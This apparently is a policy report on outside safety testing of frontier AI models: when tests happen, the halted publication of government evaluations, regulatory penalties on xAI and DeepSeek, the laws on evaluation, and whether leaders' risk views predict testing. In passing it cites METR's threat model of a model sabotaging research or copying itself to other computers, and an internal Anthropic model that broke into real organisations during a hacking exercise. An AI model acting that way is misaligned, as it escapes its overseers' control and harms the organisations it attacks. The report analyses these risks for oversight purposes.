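METR describes three ways this could happen. Thieves could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals its developer never intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to other computers. A test that starts after staff have begun using the model comes too late to prevent harm from that use. Theft is possible as long as the developer stores the weights, even if nobody is running the model.

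METR still considers testing before public release necessary, because such testing can prevent misuse by customers. But it wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training and to test for dangerous ones before using the model widely inside the company. It also recommends better security and internal monitoring, public policies on how developers handle these risks, and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

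By this argument, even the companies with the best outside testing often do it too late. OpenAI's staff were using GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 before the outside tests finished, while Meta's timing with Muse Spark was closer to what METR recommends. METR's warning about theft matters less for a developer such as DeepSeek, which plans to publish the weights anyway, but DeepSeek's staff could still misuse a model before release.

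Events in 2026 gave some support to METR's argument. One of the Anthropic models that broke into real organisations was an internal research version that the public had never used. It broke in during a hacking exercise, so earlier testing can cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent.

Early tests also go out of date, as may have happened with tests of the early version of Grok 4.20 that xAI gave to outsiders. Following METR's advice so means testing more than once, which takes more of the evaluators' time. A single test at launch is still much better than none for assessing the risk that strangers will misuse the model, but it provides little information about what happened inside the company in the months before.

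### Who is allowed to publish

The public knows about the weaknesses of DeepSeek's models because CAISI could publish its results. In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to stop. In the version the Hindustan Times reprinted, a White House spokeswoman praised Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and said the whole administration was working together.

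Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross on 26 June, asking the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" and citing the DeepSeek evaluation as an example of its value to businesses (Budd, 2026). His letter relied on the Journal's story, so it doesn't independently confirm the halt. The Associated Press provided better confirmation in November, when it reported in its own words, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

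However, the halt was not complete in the summer, as two reports appeared more than a month after the Journal's story. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July but must have been finished later, because it quotes Z.ai's market value on 17 July. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out on 23 July. Officials may have lifted the order, made an exception for Chinese models or allowed these two reports for some other reason.

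An exception for Chinese models would fit the AI Action Plan, under which CAISI is supposed to publish on them. It would also make the published evidence more one-sided, because the government would keep publicizing the failings of DeepSeek and Z.ai but not those of American developers, including the ones that report little outside testing.

CAISI's reports had stopped including results on political content before June. The V4 Pro report of 1 May had none, and neither did the later one on GLM-5.2. On 13 August Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department about this in a letter, complaining that CAISI had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). The Associated Press later described Congress as asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports, which is broader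 than Khanna's complaint.

The executive order signed on 2 June could keep more results secret. According to Budd, it calls for a classified process to measure the hacking abilities of advanced models and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. Keeping a working method of attack secret is reasonable, but withholding a figure such as the 94% jailbreak rate is much harder to justify, because users can learn about the risk from it without anyone learning how to break the model.

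In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September.

Other evaluators can replace only part of CAISI's work. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and test its refusals, but running the same hacking tests on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 with the filters off requires the developers' cooperation, which few outsiders have. UK AISI has such access and still publishes, but a group like Fangcun has to use the public API. Private evaluation firms also depend on the developers. In the fuller version of its November story, carried by the Argentine newspaper La Nación, the Associated Press noted that AI companies can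 limit those firms' access or stop using them.

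## Have governments or customers penalised developers that avoid outside testing?

No government or customer is publicly known to have penalised a frontier developer for releasing a model without outside safety tests. xAI and DeepSeek, which report little or no outside testing, have faced official action in several countries, but over illegal images, personal data or Chinese control. Anthropic, which uses outside testers, lost a Pentagon contract and had a model suspended.

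The stated reason for a penalty determines what a developer must do to avoid another. Only a penalty for missing tests gives a developer a direct reason to hire an evaluator. A developer punished for harmful images can add a filter instead, and one banned for being Chinese can do almost nothing.

| Who acted, and when | Against | Stated ground | Type of ground | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
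| European Commission, January 2026 | X, over Grok | X may not have assessed Grok's risks before adding it | Missing assessment by X itself; harm | Undecided |
| Ofcom (UK), January 2026 | X, over Grok | Illegal images; poor risk assessment | Harm; missing assessment by X itself | No finding announced |
| Malaysia and Indonesia, January 2026 | Grok | Sexualised images | Harm | Temporary bans |
| California's attorney general, January 2026 | xAI | Illegal images | Harm | Demand to stop |
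| Virginia and Oregon, November 2026 | SpaceX, X and the former xAI | Misleading safety claims; in Oregon, also weak safeguards | Harm | Undecided |
| Ireland's data regulator, November 2026 | X, over Grok | Training on other people's data | Data protection | Training on that data halted for now |
| Italy's data regulator, January 2025 | DeepSeek | Handling of users' data | Data protection | Order to stop processing Italians' data |
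| Australia, Taiwan, Texas and others, from early 2025 | DeepSeek | Security of government data; Chinese control | Nationality; data protection | Bans on government devices |
| Pentagon, March 2026 | Anthropic | Dispute over military use | None of the four | Named a supply-chain risk |
| US Commerce Department, June 2026 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | National security | None of the four | Suspended |

### The official actions over Grok's images

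In December 2025 xAI gave all users Grok's tools for generating and editing images, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026). People on X, the social network that Musk also owns, began asking Grok to undress strangers in photos, and governments acted within weeks. The lawsuit cites an estimate that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, about 23,000 of them depicting children, according to Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026). The New Republic's *Two States Sue Elon Musk’s AI Company Over Deepfake Porn* puts the total lower, at more than 1.8 million in just over a week.

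On 16 January 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that xAI must stop creating and spreading the images and report back within five days (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). He based the demand on state laws about intimate images, child abuse material and unfair business practices. He did not cite California's new law on frontier AI, which had been in force for two weeks.

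In the same month, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI demanding action. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* quotes them telling the company to "devote sufficient attention and resources" to preventing such abuse. That could include testing, but the quoted passage doesn't mention it. The Washington State Attorney General's Office lists Virginia and Oregon, which sued in November, among the signatories.

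The European Commission's investigation of X comes closest to punishing a company for missing tests. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess and reduce the risks of their services. The Commission said in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had sent it a risk assessment of Grok's functions before adding them to the platform. If X had not, the Commission could penalise it for skipping a safety step before release, regardless of whether harm followed.

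X's published reports suggest that it skipped at least part of this work. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that none of X's three yearly risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a system closely related to it. This part of the case could fail if X persuades the Commission otherwise.

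Even if X loses, the precedent would do little to encourage outside testing, because X could have met this duty with its own staff. The duty falls on X because it is a very large platform, not because its sister company trains a frontier model. The rule would not apply if DeepSeek published a new model without testing it, unless a large platform built the model into its service.

Britain's case has similar limits. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) began on 12 January and covers the illegal images and the quality of X's risk assessment. X also had to update that assessment before making significant changes to its service, according to the Law Society Gazette's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). Adding an image editor that anyone can use on anyone's photo seems to be such a change.

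Ofcom narrowed the investigation on 14 October. It had found that accounts that had not proved their age could view some age-restricted pornography on X, a fault unrelated to the Grok reports, and X fixed it immediately. Ofcom then stopped investigating X's compliance with the duties that specifically protect children, but continued to investigate its compliance with those on illegal content. Nine months into the investigation, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, the step that comes before any fine. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

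The American lawsuits are about what the companies told the public. In *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), the City of Baltimore seeks civil penalties under its consumer protection law. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, and both say the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. The newsletter Popular AI (2026) notes in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* that Oregon, unlike Virginia, also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful. Oregon could therefore win that part of its case even if the companies had promised nothing.

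Virginia's lawsuit also criticises xAI for investing little in safety, alleging that its safety team had only two or three people before the image tool's launch, according to Fox 5 DC. Virginia uses this as evidence of carelessness, but its legal claim is that the companies deceived consumers. Before Virginia sued, the companies declined to sign an agreement to comply with the law.

Rankin reported that the developer, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, said it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" misused the tool. The Justice Department argued in August that only the users were to blame, The New Republic reported. If the courts accepted that argument, developers would have less reason to look for this kind of misuse before a release.

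Gerke reported in *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* that the Irish data regulator had temporarily stopped X from using third parties' data to train Grok. The action was unrelated to the images, and an outside test for dangerous abilities would not have prevented the problem.

Outside testing might not have prevented the images either, because outsiders mostly test for hacking, weapons and deception. A test of everyday harms, like the one Handshake AI did for Meta, would have had a better chance. But xAI sold a "spicy mode" that produced explicit content, so it knew roughly what the tool was for. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, wrote that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". If he is right, an evaluator would mostly have told xAI what it already knew.

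### What xAI gained in the meantime

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which all had established outside testing programmes, received contracts with the same ceiling. xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card five days earlier, one day after Grok praised Hitler on X.

The Pentagon kept working with xAI despite the image scandal. On 12 January 2026, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon would use Grok on its networks, including classified ones. In May xAI signed its testing agreement with CAISI, which could lead to more outside testing, but xAI did not have to show any past testing to get the Pentagon contract.

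Businesses could also still buy Grok through Google Cloud, which offered Grok 4.3 from late May even though Google competes with xAI and has its own outside testing programme. The gaps in xAI's testing did not keep Grok off a major platform, but this doesn't mean that Google approved of xAI's safety work, because cloud companies usually want to offer a wide choice of models.

The scandal may even have led customers to spend more at first. In January X limited image editing to paying subscribers. Revenue from purchases in X's mobile app then rose 18% in one day, according to Fox 5 DC's account of the Virginia complaint. A one-day rise is weak evidence of lasting growth, and the attorney general has an interest in showing that the company profited.

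### The bans on DeepSeek

Governments acted against DeepSeek within days of R1's success in January 2025. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what personal data it collected, where it stored that data and whether it trained models on it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante called the answer completely insufficient and ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

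South Korea also acted over data. New downloads of the DeepSeek app stopped there in February 2025 while the company dealt with the privacy regulator's concerns. They resumed in April after the company made changes, which makes this the more encouraging case for a regulator.

The bans on government devices were instead meant to address security risks. Australia banned DeepSeek from government systems in early February 2025, saying it posed an unacceptable security risk. Its home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the approach did not depend on a product's country of origin. But Taiwan's digital ministry warned that a Chinese product could leak government data, and Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, said he would not let the Chinese Communist Party infiltrate the state through apps that harvest data.

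None of these governments complained that outsiders had not tested R1 before its release. DeepSeek could have published reports from every evaluator that OpenAI uses and still have faced the same bans, because its servers would have remained in China. CAISI's findings on hijacking and jailbreaks came eight months later, too late to influence the first decisions, though they may have made some governments less willing to reverse them.

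The bans also affected DeepSeek's app much more than its model. Anyone can run R1 on a server outside China, which removes most of the concern about data. Microsoft did so within two weeks of R1's release by adding it to its Azure cloud service. In May 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate that the company did not let its employees use the DeepSeek app because of data storage in China and possible propaganda.

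Microsoft said it had red-teamed DeepSeek's R1 and evaluated its safety before offering it on Azure. A company that deploys an open-weight model can therefore do some of the tests the developer skipped. This protects the company's own customers but removes one reason for it to press the developer. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose steeply despite the bans.

### How Anthropic was penalised anyway

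Outside testing did not protect Anthropic from losing a government contract. In July 2025, it received the same Pentagon contract as xAI. The Pentagon later demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and forfeited the contract.

In March 2026 the Pentagon named Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over how the military could use its models. Nobody claimed that Anthropic had tested them too little. The label is meant for suppliers through which an enemy could spy on or sabotage military systems, and it can also keep a company's products out of defence contractors' work. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

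Anthropic's other penalty followed the June release of Fable 5, a version of its Mythos system with added safeguards. Within days, the Commerce Department ordered the model's suspension under an export-control directive that cited national security. The Future of Life Institute notes that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. UK AISI had looked for vulnerabilities in both companies' models, so the developers with more outside testing faced these restrictions, while Grok 4.5 came out in July without any publicly known restriction.

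The two companies' models were better at hacking than Grok, which is enough to explain why they worried officials more, so it would be wrong to conclude that the Commerce Department punished the companies for being tested. But Anthropic had told the public in detail that Mythos could find and exploit unknown software flaws, and other developers could still decide they are better off not looking for such abilities, since they would then have nothing alarming to publish. That would not reliably protect them, because officials can measure a model's abilities themselves, as CAISI did with Kimi K3.

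### What the law requires

Only one of the main Western rules for frontier developers comes close to requiring outside tests of a model.

| Rule | What it says about outsiders | Does it require outside tests of the model? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories use independent external evaluators for models with systemic risk | Yes, with exceptions | Published July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers state how far third parties were involved | No | January 2026 |
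| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers state how far third parties were involved | No | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Auditors check yearly whether the developer complies | No | Audits from 2028 |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find faults, but does not specify who must do this. Companies can sign the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Appendix 3.5 of the code calls for signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate the model in addition to their own tests, and Appendix 3.4 covers the time, access and staff that evaluators need.

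A signatory that can't find qualified evaluators may skip this step, but only if it looked for them early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The other exception is for a model at least as safe as an existing one. It could cover a small update such as Grok 4.1, but would be much harder to use for Grok 4.5, the first model in a new family.

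OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the EU's entire General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but this contains the rules on outside evaluators, so xAI made the same commitment on outside testing as the others. Meta refused to sign and has to show another way that it complies with the AI Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025.

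xAI and Mistral therefore promised outside evaluation and then released models for which they reported none. That looks like a breach, but it may not be one. Signatories send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, and need to publish only summaries, and only in some cases. Either company could have described outside tests there, or explained why an exception applied. The public can't tell.

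In August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to fine frontier AI developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has not announced any fines over outside testing.

The one known claim that xAI tried to avoid EU testing comes from Devin Kim, who worked there until September 2025 and says the company fired him for raising safety concerns. His lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight allege in *Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba misdescribed a coding model, Grok Code 1, in August 2025 to avoid tests that EU law required. Musk "ultimately had to intervene", according to the complaint.

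This is one side's account in an employment dispute, and no court has ruled on it. The complaint doesn't specify which tests Ba wanted to avoid or whether outsiders would have done them. If the account is true, it suggests that the EU rules had some influence inside xAI even before anyone could fine the company, since Ba thought they were worth evading and Musk wanted to comply.

California's law is easier to satisfy, since a developer can comply by reporting that it used no outside testers. The developer can't legally invent an outside test, because the law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.5% of the maximum value of xAI's Pentagon contract.

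Grok 4.5's model card contains no statement about third parties. If SpaceXAI didn't publish one elsewhere, California would have an obvious case to bring. Bonta, who enforces this law, showed in his January letter about images that he is willing to confront the company, but he has announced no action over the missing statement. He may have found it in another document, or he may consider its absence less urgent than child abuse material.

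New York's law caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer follows the law and its own safety framework, but they will not test the model. xAI's August 2025 framework made outside review optional, so a developer with a similar framework could pass the audit every year without any outside testing.

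The White House accord has a similar weakness. Trump and the heads of six companies, including xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The auditor could review a company's controls without running its model. xAI also got the same public credit for signing as companies that had named their evaluators for years.

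### Buyers, insurers and investors

Customers could penalise a developer without a new law by refusing to buy models that lack outside testing. The US government is probably the buyer best placed to do this. In guidance from December 2025, the White House budget office tells agencies to ask sellers of language models for documents such as a model card, so that agencies can check that the models are politically neutral. A developer could apparently satisfy this guidance with a card like Grok 4.5's, which describes no outside safety tests.

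No large private buyer is publicly known to have rejected a model because outsiders had not tested it for dangerous abilities. Some may have done so privately, since companies seldom announce which suppliers they turned down. But most buyers have little reason to demand such tests, and are more likely to demand tests of whether a model can be hijacked. A bank that uses Grok to summarise documents could lose its own data to a hijacking attack, while a pathogen made with Grok's help would threaten the bank no more than anyone else.

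Insurers have more reason to care about rare disasters because they pay for them. So far they seem to have responded by avoiding the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Such an exclusion would apply whether or not a model had been well tested. No insurer is publicly known to charge a frontier developer less because outsiders tested its models.

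No evidence has been found that the documents for SpaceX's share offer treated the lack of outside testing as a risk, or that investors asked for such tests. The documents might have been expected to mention it, because a company that sells shares to the public has to warn buyers about serious risks. In June 2026 Kim's lawyers wrote that the offer was imminent and likely to be the largest in history. The lawsuits over Grok's images are a more obvious worry for shareholders, since they could cost the company money directly.

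### Which penalties could change what developers do

The weak disclosure laws may deter developers from skipping outside testing more than the fines alone would. A developer that writes "no third party was involved" at every release creates a record that a lawyer could use after an accident and that a journalist or rival could easily quote. A large company can afford a $1 million fine but may not want to explain that statement in court. The cheapest way to avoid making it is to hire at least one evaluator, so the laws could lead to small, easy tests rather than thorough ones.

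The EU's fines could deter developers because nobody knows how strictly the AI Office will use its new power, and a fine could reach 3% of worldwide revenue. A company that sells in Europe may prefer to pay for two or three weeks of testing rather than take that risk. The effect will fade if several years pass without a fine.

The actions over Grok's images have been much more visible, but they give xAI little reason to commission outside tests because the company could satisfy most of the regulators by blocking certain edits. It had apparently not done so by November, when Virginia's investigators found that Grok still turned ordinary photos of real people into sexualised images, according to Fox 5 DC. The cases are also slow. Vergnolle warns that European regulators are under heavy American pressure to enforce the Digital Services Act less strictly, and that failure in a case this clear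 would make harder ones look hopeless.

xAI's reports on outside testing show no steady response to the pressure. The outside tests of Grok 4.20's refusals, which it reported in April 2026, could have been a reaction to the scandal, although the testers focused on catastrophic risks and not on images. But the company then reported none for Grok 4.5 in July, while regulators on both sides of the Atlantic still had open cases.

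The two state lawsuits could push developers in opposite directions. If Virginia wins because the companies made false promises about safeguards, other developers may promise less, and a few may stop describing their outside tests in case someone later calls the description misleading. If Oregon wins on its broader claim, staying silent would be much less useful, because a developer would need evidence that its safeguards were adequate when it released the model. A report from an outside evaluator is some of the best evidence it could have.

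## Do leaders' views of AI risk explain which companies test?

If no government or customer penalises a developer for skipping outside tests, its decision to pay for them before release may depend on whether its leaders think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. If this explanation is right, companies with worried leaders should report more testing than others. A company's testing should also increase when its leader becomes more worried or when a more worried leader takes over.

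The first prediction holds for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral, but fails badly for xAI. The second does worse.

### What the leaders have said

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has given some of the most specific warnings. In 2023 he told Congress that AI could help people make biological weapons within two to three years. In a 2026 essay he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%, according to the Future of Life Institute, whose index collects leaders' statements.

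Sam Altman of OpenAI has become more relaxed about AI risk. In 2015 he said that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and in 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In 2025 he wrote that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable".

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2023 that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. In 2025 he called deception by AI "incredibly dangerous" and talked about encouraging government security institutes to investigate it. But Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, said that year that the biggest risk could be "missing out".

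Elon Musk began warning about AI before he had an AI company. He called it humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, told senators in 2023 that there was some chance it would kill everyone, and said in 2024 that there was a 10–20% chance of it going bad.

Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that deception by AI was a longer-term, theoretical risk and that Meta focused more on the risks it could already see. He did think worrying about biological weapons made sense. The Institute described him and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, as the strongest opponents of existential-risk concerns at any major company. Before joining Meta, however, Alexandr Wang warned in a 2025 paper with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt that superintelligent systems could help rogue actors "engineer bioweapons and hack critical infrastructure".

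Arthur Mensch of Mistral is the most dismissive of AI risk. In 2024 he said that talk of human-level AI was "about creating God", and in February 2026 he called warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics". He argues that large companies exaggerate the danger to win rules that would shut out smaller competitors. Mistral is one of those competitors, so he has an interest in making that argument.

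Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely speaks in public. In 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told the company not to talk to the media without approval, so his silence is not evidence that he is unconcerned about AI risk.

### Probabilities, signatures and regulation

A leader can show concern by naming a probability, signing a public statement or supporting regulation. These don't always go together.

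| Leader | Stated chance of catastrophe | Public statement signed | Position on regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | About 25% (2026) | Extinction statement (2023) | Cautiously supported California's SB 1047; Anthropic backed SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 |
| Altman, OpenAI | None listed | Extinction statement (2023) | Urged licensing and outside audits in 2023; OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but backed SB 315 |
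| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | None listed | Extinction statement (2023) | Google DeepMind opposed SB 1047 |
| Musk, xAI | 10–20% (2024) | Pause letter (2023) | Supported SB 1047; xAI took no public position on SB 53 or SB 315 |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | None listed | None listed | Meta lobbied against SB 1047 |
| Mensch, Mistral | None listed | None listed | Called the EU's AI Act far from ideal but "workable" (2025) |
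| Liang, DeepSeek | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Peng Zhang, Z.ai | None listed | Superintelligence statement (2025) | None listed |

The probabilities are the least useful of the three because only two leaders gave one, and Musk's "goes bad" may not mean the same thing as Amodei's "catastrophic".

Signatures on the extinction statement fit the explanation best. The Center for AI Safety published the statement in 2023, calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. All three chief executives who signed it run companies that name their outside evaluators. The Institute lists two of xAI's co-founders as signatories, but not Musk. However, Robertson (2026) reported that in 2023, shortly before he incorporated xAI, Musk signed a letter asking for a pause in the development of giant AI models, which was a much bigger demand. This weakens the argument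 that xAI fits the explanation because Musk was never worried about AI risk.

A company can want outside tests without wanting a law that requires them, so its leaders' views on regulation are a poor guide to whether it tests. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have set safety requirements for large models. OpenAI argued that requirements such as third-party evaluations would hold back innovation, although it already used outside evaluators. Its co-founder Greg Brockman also co-founded Leading the Future, a political group that opposes "burdensome regulation" and counts mandatory safety testing before release as an example. OpenAI says it doesn't fund such groups directly.

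Musk supported SB 1047, and xAI reports far less testing than OpenAI.

### Where the companies fall

The table below compares each chief executive's stated concern about AI risk with the outside testing the company reports. DeepSeek and Alibaba are missing because their leaders have said too little to classify.

| | Names outsiders who tested its flagship for dangerous abilities or tendencies | Reports no such testing, or doesn't name the testers |
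|---|---|---|
| **Leader has warned of catastrophe** | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | xAI, Z.ai |
| **Leader has doubted or played down the danger** | Meta | Mistral |

Four of the seven companies fit the explanation, or five if Wang's views count for Meta instead of Zuckerberg's. Seven companies are too few to show much, and the ones that fit may not be independent of each other. For example, Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, so the two companies may share habits as well as beliefs.

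Z.ai is an overlooked exception to the link between leaders' concern about AI risk and external testing. In October 2025 its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, the only chief executive of the nine companies to do so. Yet Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing of its next flagship, GLM-5. Zhang could be sincere and still see no need to test GLM-5, since he may think it is nowhere near superintelligence.

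### Musk's warnings and xAI's record

Musk fits this explanation less well than Zhang does, because he has warned about AI for more than a decade and has much more control over his company's resources. In 2025, when xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, Nolan pointed out the contrast with Musk's warnings. xAI had also signed the 2024 international commitments in Seoul, which ask companies to explain how, if at all, outsiders are involved in assessing risks. It has explained this in only a sentence or two, and for some models not at all.

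Musk's concern also can't explain why xAI reports outside tests of some Grok models and not others, because he gave much the same warnings throughout. The difference must have another cause, possibly one as minor as who wrote each model card.

Musk repeated the warnings under oath in spring 2026, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that he argued AI could end up "killing us all" unless people kept it away from anyone seeking to profit from it. This testimony is weak evidence of what he believes, because appearing to defend safety helped his case.

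According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, Musk conceded that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", and answered "Yes" when OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether xAI suffered from that risk. That belief gives him an especially good reason to let outsiders check xAI's models.

Savitt also asked whether Musk knew about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a system card. Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?" The reply is weak evidence, because xAI calls its own versions model cards and Axios took the answer for trolling.

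The OpenAI trial was unlikely to reveal why xAI tests so little. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reported that Musk tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial. But Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reported that the judge told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity, and said that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

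### Whether testing follows changes in view

Meta is weak evidence for the second prediction, because the growth in its reported outside testing coincided with a change in who was in charge, probably not a change in any leader's views. That testing grew from nothing for Llama 4 to ten named organisations for Muse Spark. Between the two releases, a more worried person took charge of Meta's AI work, and LeCun left five months before Muse Spark came out. There is little sign that Zuckerberg changed his mind. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta put more emphasis on catastrophic risk after the 2025 reorganisation, but its evidence is Wang's statements and an updated safety framework, not anything new from Zuckerberg.

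Leaders' views might still explain testing if the views that matter are those of whoever runs the AI unit, but the outside tests of Muse Spark don't match Wang's stated fears very well, or Zuckerberg's. Wang warned about rogue actors using AI for hacking and biological weapons. Outsiders tested the model for hacking and for deception, which Zuckerberg had called a theoretical risk, but apparently not for its abilities in biology.

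Wang has also given a commercial reason for caution, which supports testing even for someone who doesn't expect a catastrophe. In 2026 he said of Meta's planned personal AI that people "aren't going to hire us for the job" unless the company acts responsibly.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, outside testing hasn't followed how worried their leaders sound either. Altman sounded much calmer in 2025 than in 2023, yet OpenAI had nine outside testers for GPT-5 that year. Amodei's warnings became sharper in 2026, while the number of outside evaluators Anthropic named fell from two to one. The Institute similarly notes that in February 2026, soon after Amodei's essay, Anthropic replaced some of its binding safety commitments with industry-wide recommendations that it doesn't promise to follow alone.

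These comparisons are rough because the number of evaluators is a poor measure of how thorough the testing was. But a leader's growing alarm doesn't seem to lead to more outside testing by itself, and an existing testing programme can apparently continue after the company's leader becomes more optimistic.

### Replies that could save the explanation

Musk might want outside testing but distrust the firms that do it, several of which seem to be paid by OpenAI. Evidence for this would be xAI turning down some evaluators and hiring others it trusted more, but no such refusal is publicly known. xAI also signed a testing agreement with CAISI and used Scale AI, in which Meta owns a large stake, so it doesn't seem especially worried about evaluators' ties to its rivals.

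A leader who worries about AI risk may think that a careful company must reach powerful AI first, and that waiting for outside testers would help a careless one win. To support this explanation for xAI, internal records would have to show that the company considered outside tests and rejected them because of the delay. Anthropic's safety framework lets it consider the risk from competitors' models when deciding whether to go ahead, but the company still gives UK AISI early access. Wanting to stay ahead therefore doesn't rule out testing that can run alongside other work.

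Musk may think that xAI's own tests for dangerous abilities are enough. This explanation would need evidence that he knew about those tests and had good reason to trust them. Such trust would be hard to justify, because one of the index's reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, and xAI had to correct the results of one of its own refusal tests. He could still have been confident without having looked closely.

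Musk and Zhang could both believe that superintelligence may kill everyone but that today's models can't. If so, we would expect their companies to test more as their models become more capable. xAI's record doesn't show this so far, since it reported some outside safety testing for earlier models but none for Grok 4.5.

Leaders' statements about AI risk may not reflect what they believe. Musk, for example, may exaggerate his fears when it suits him. Savitt suggested that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in control. Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI and wanted it to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). But both men opposed Musk in the lawsuit, and his lawyers attacked Altman's honesty in turn.

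There is also evidence that Musk is sincere. He warned about AI years before founding xAI, and he supported SB 1047 even though it could have imposed costs on his own company. Private messages from before his rivalry with OpenAI would be better evidence than his court testimony.

This last reply can easily become circular. If xAI's lack of testing proves that Musk isn't really worried, and his lack of worry explains the lack of testing, no company could count against the explanation. Evidence about his beliefs has to come from outside xAI's testing record.

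The Institute's expert panel found that leaders' public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The panel noted a gap between what Musk says and what xAI does, and contrasted Hassabis's public messages with Google's behaviour in politics.

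The finding is a good reason not to predict a company's conduct from its leader's speeches, but it isn't mainly about testing. Much of the evidence was about lobbying, and two of the three companies criticised name their outside evaluators. The finding also depends on seven experts' judgments of what counts as a divergence.

### Who decides about testing

A leader's beliefs can affect testing only if they influence the people who arrange it. The safety frameworks that the Institute reviewed mostly describe who approves a release, and that person may not be the one who hires the evaluators.

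| Company | Who approves a release | What the framework says about further checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer; the chief executive has the final say on whether the risk assessment is adequate | A yearly outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures |
| OpenAI | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | The group may seek outside opinions; a board committee can reverse decisions |
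| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "governance function" | No audit described |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Either can request more testing before approving a release |
| xAI | Nobody named | No oversight body or audit described |

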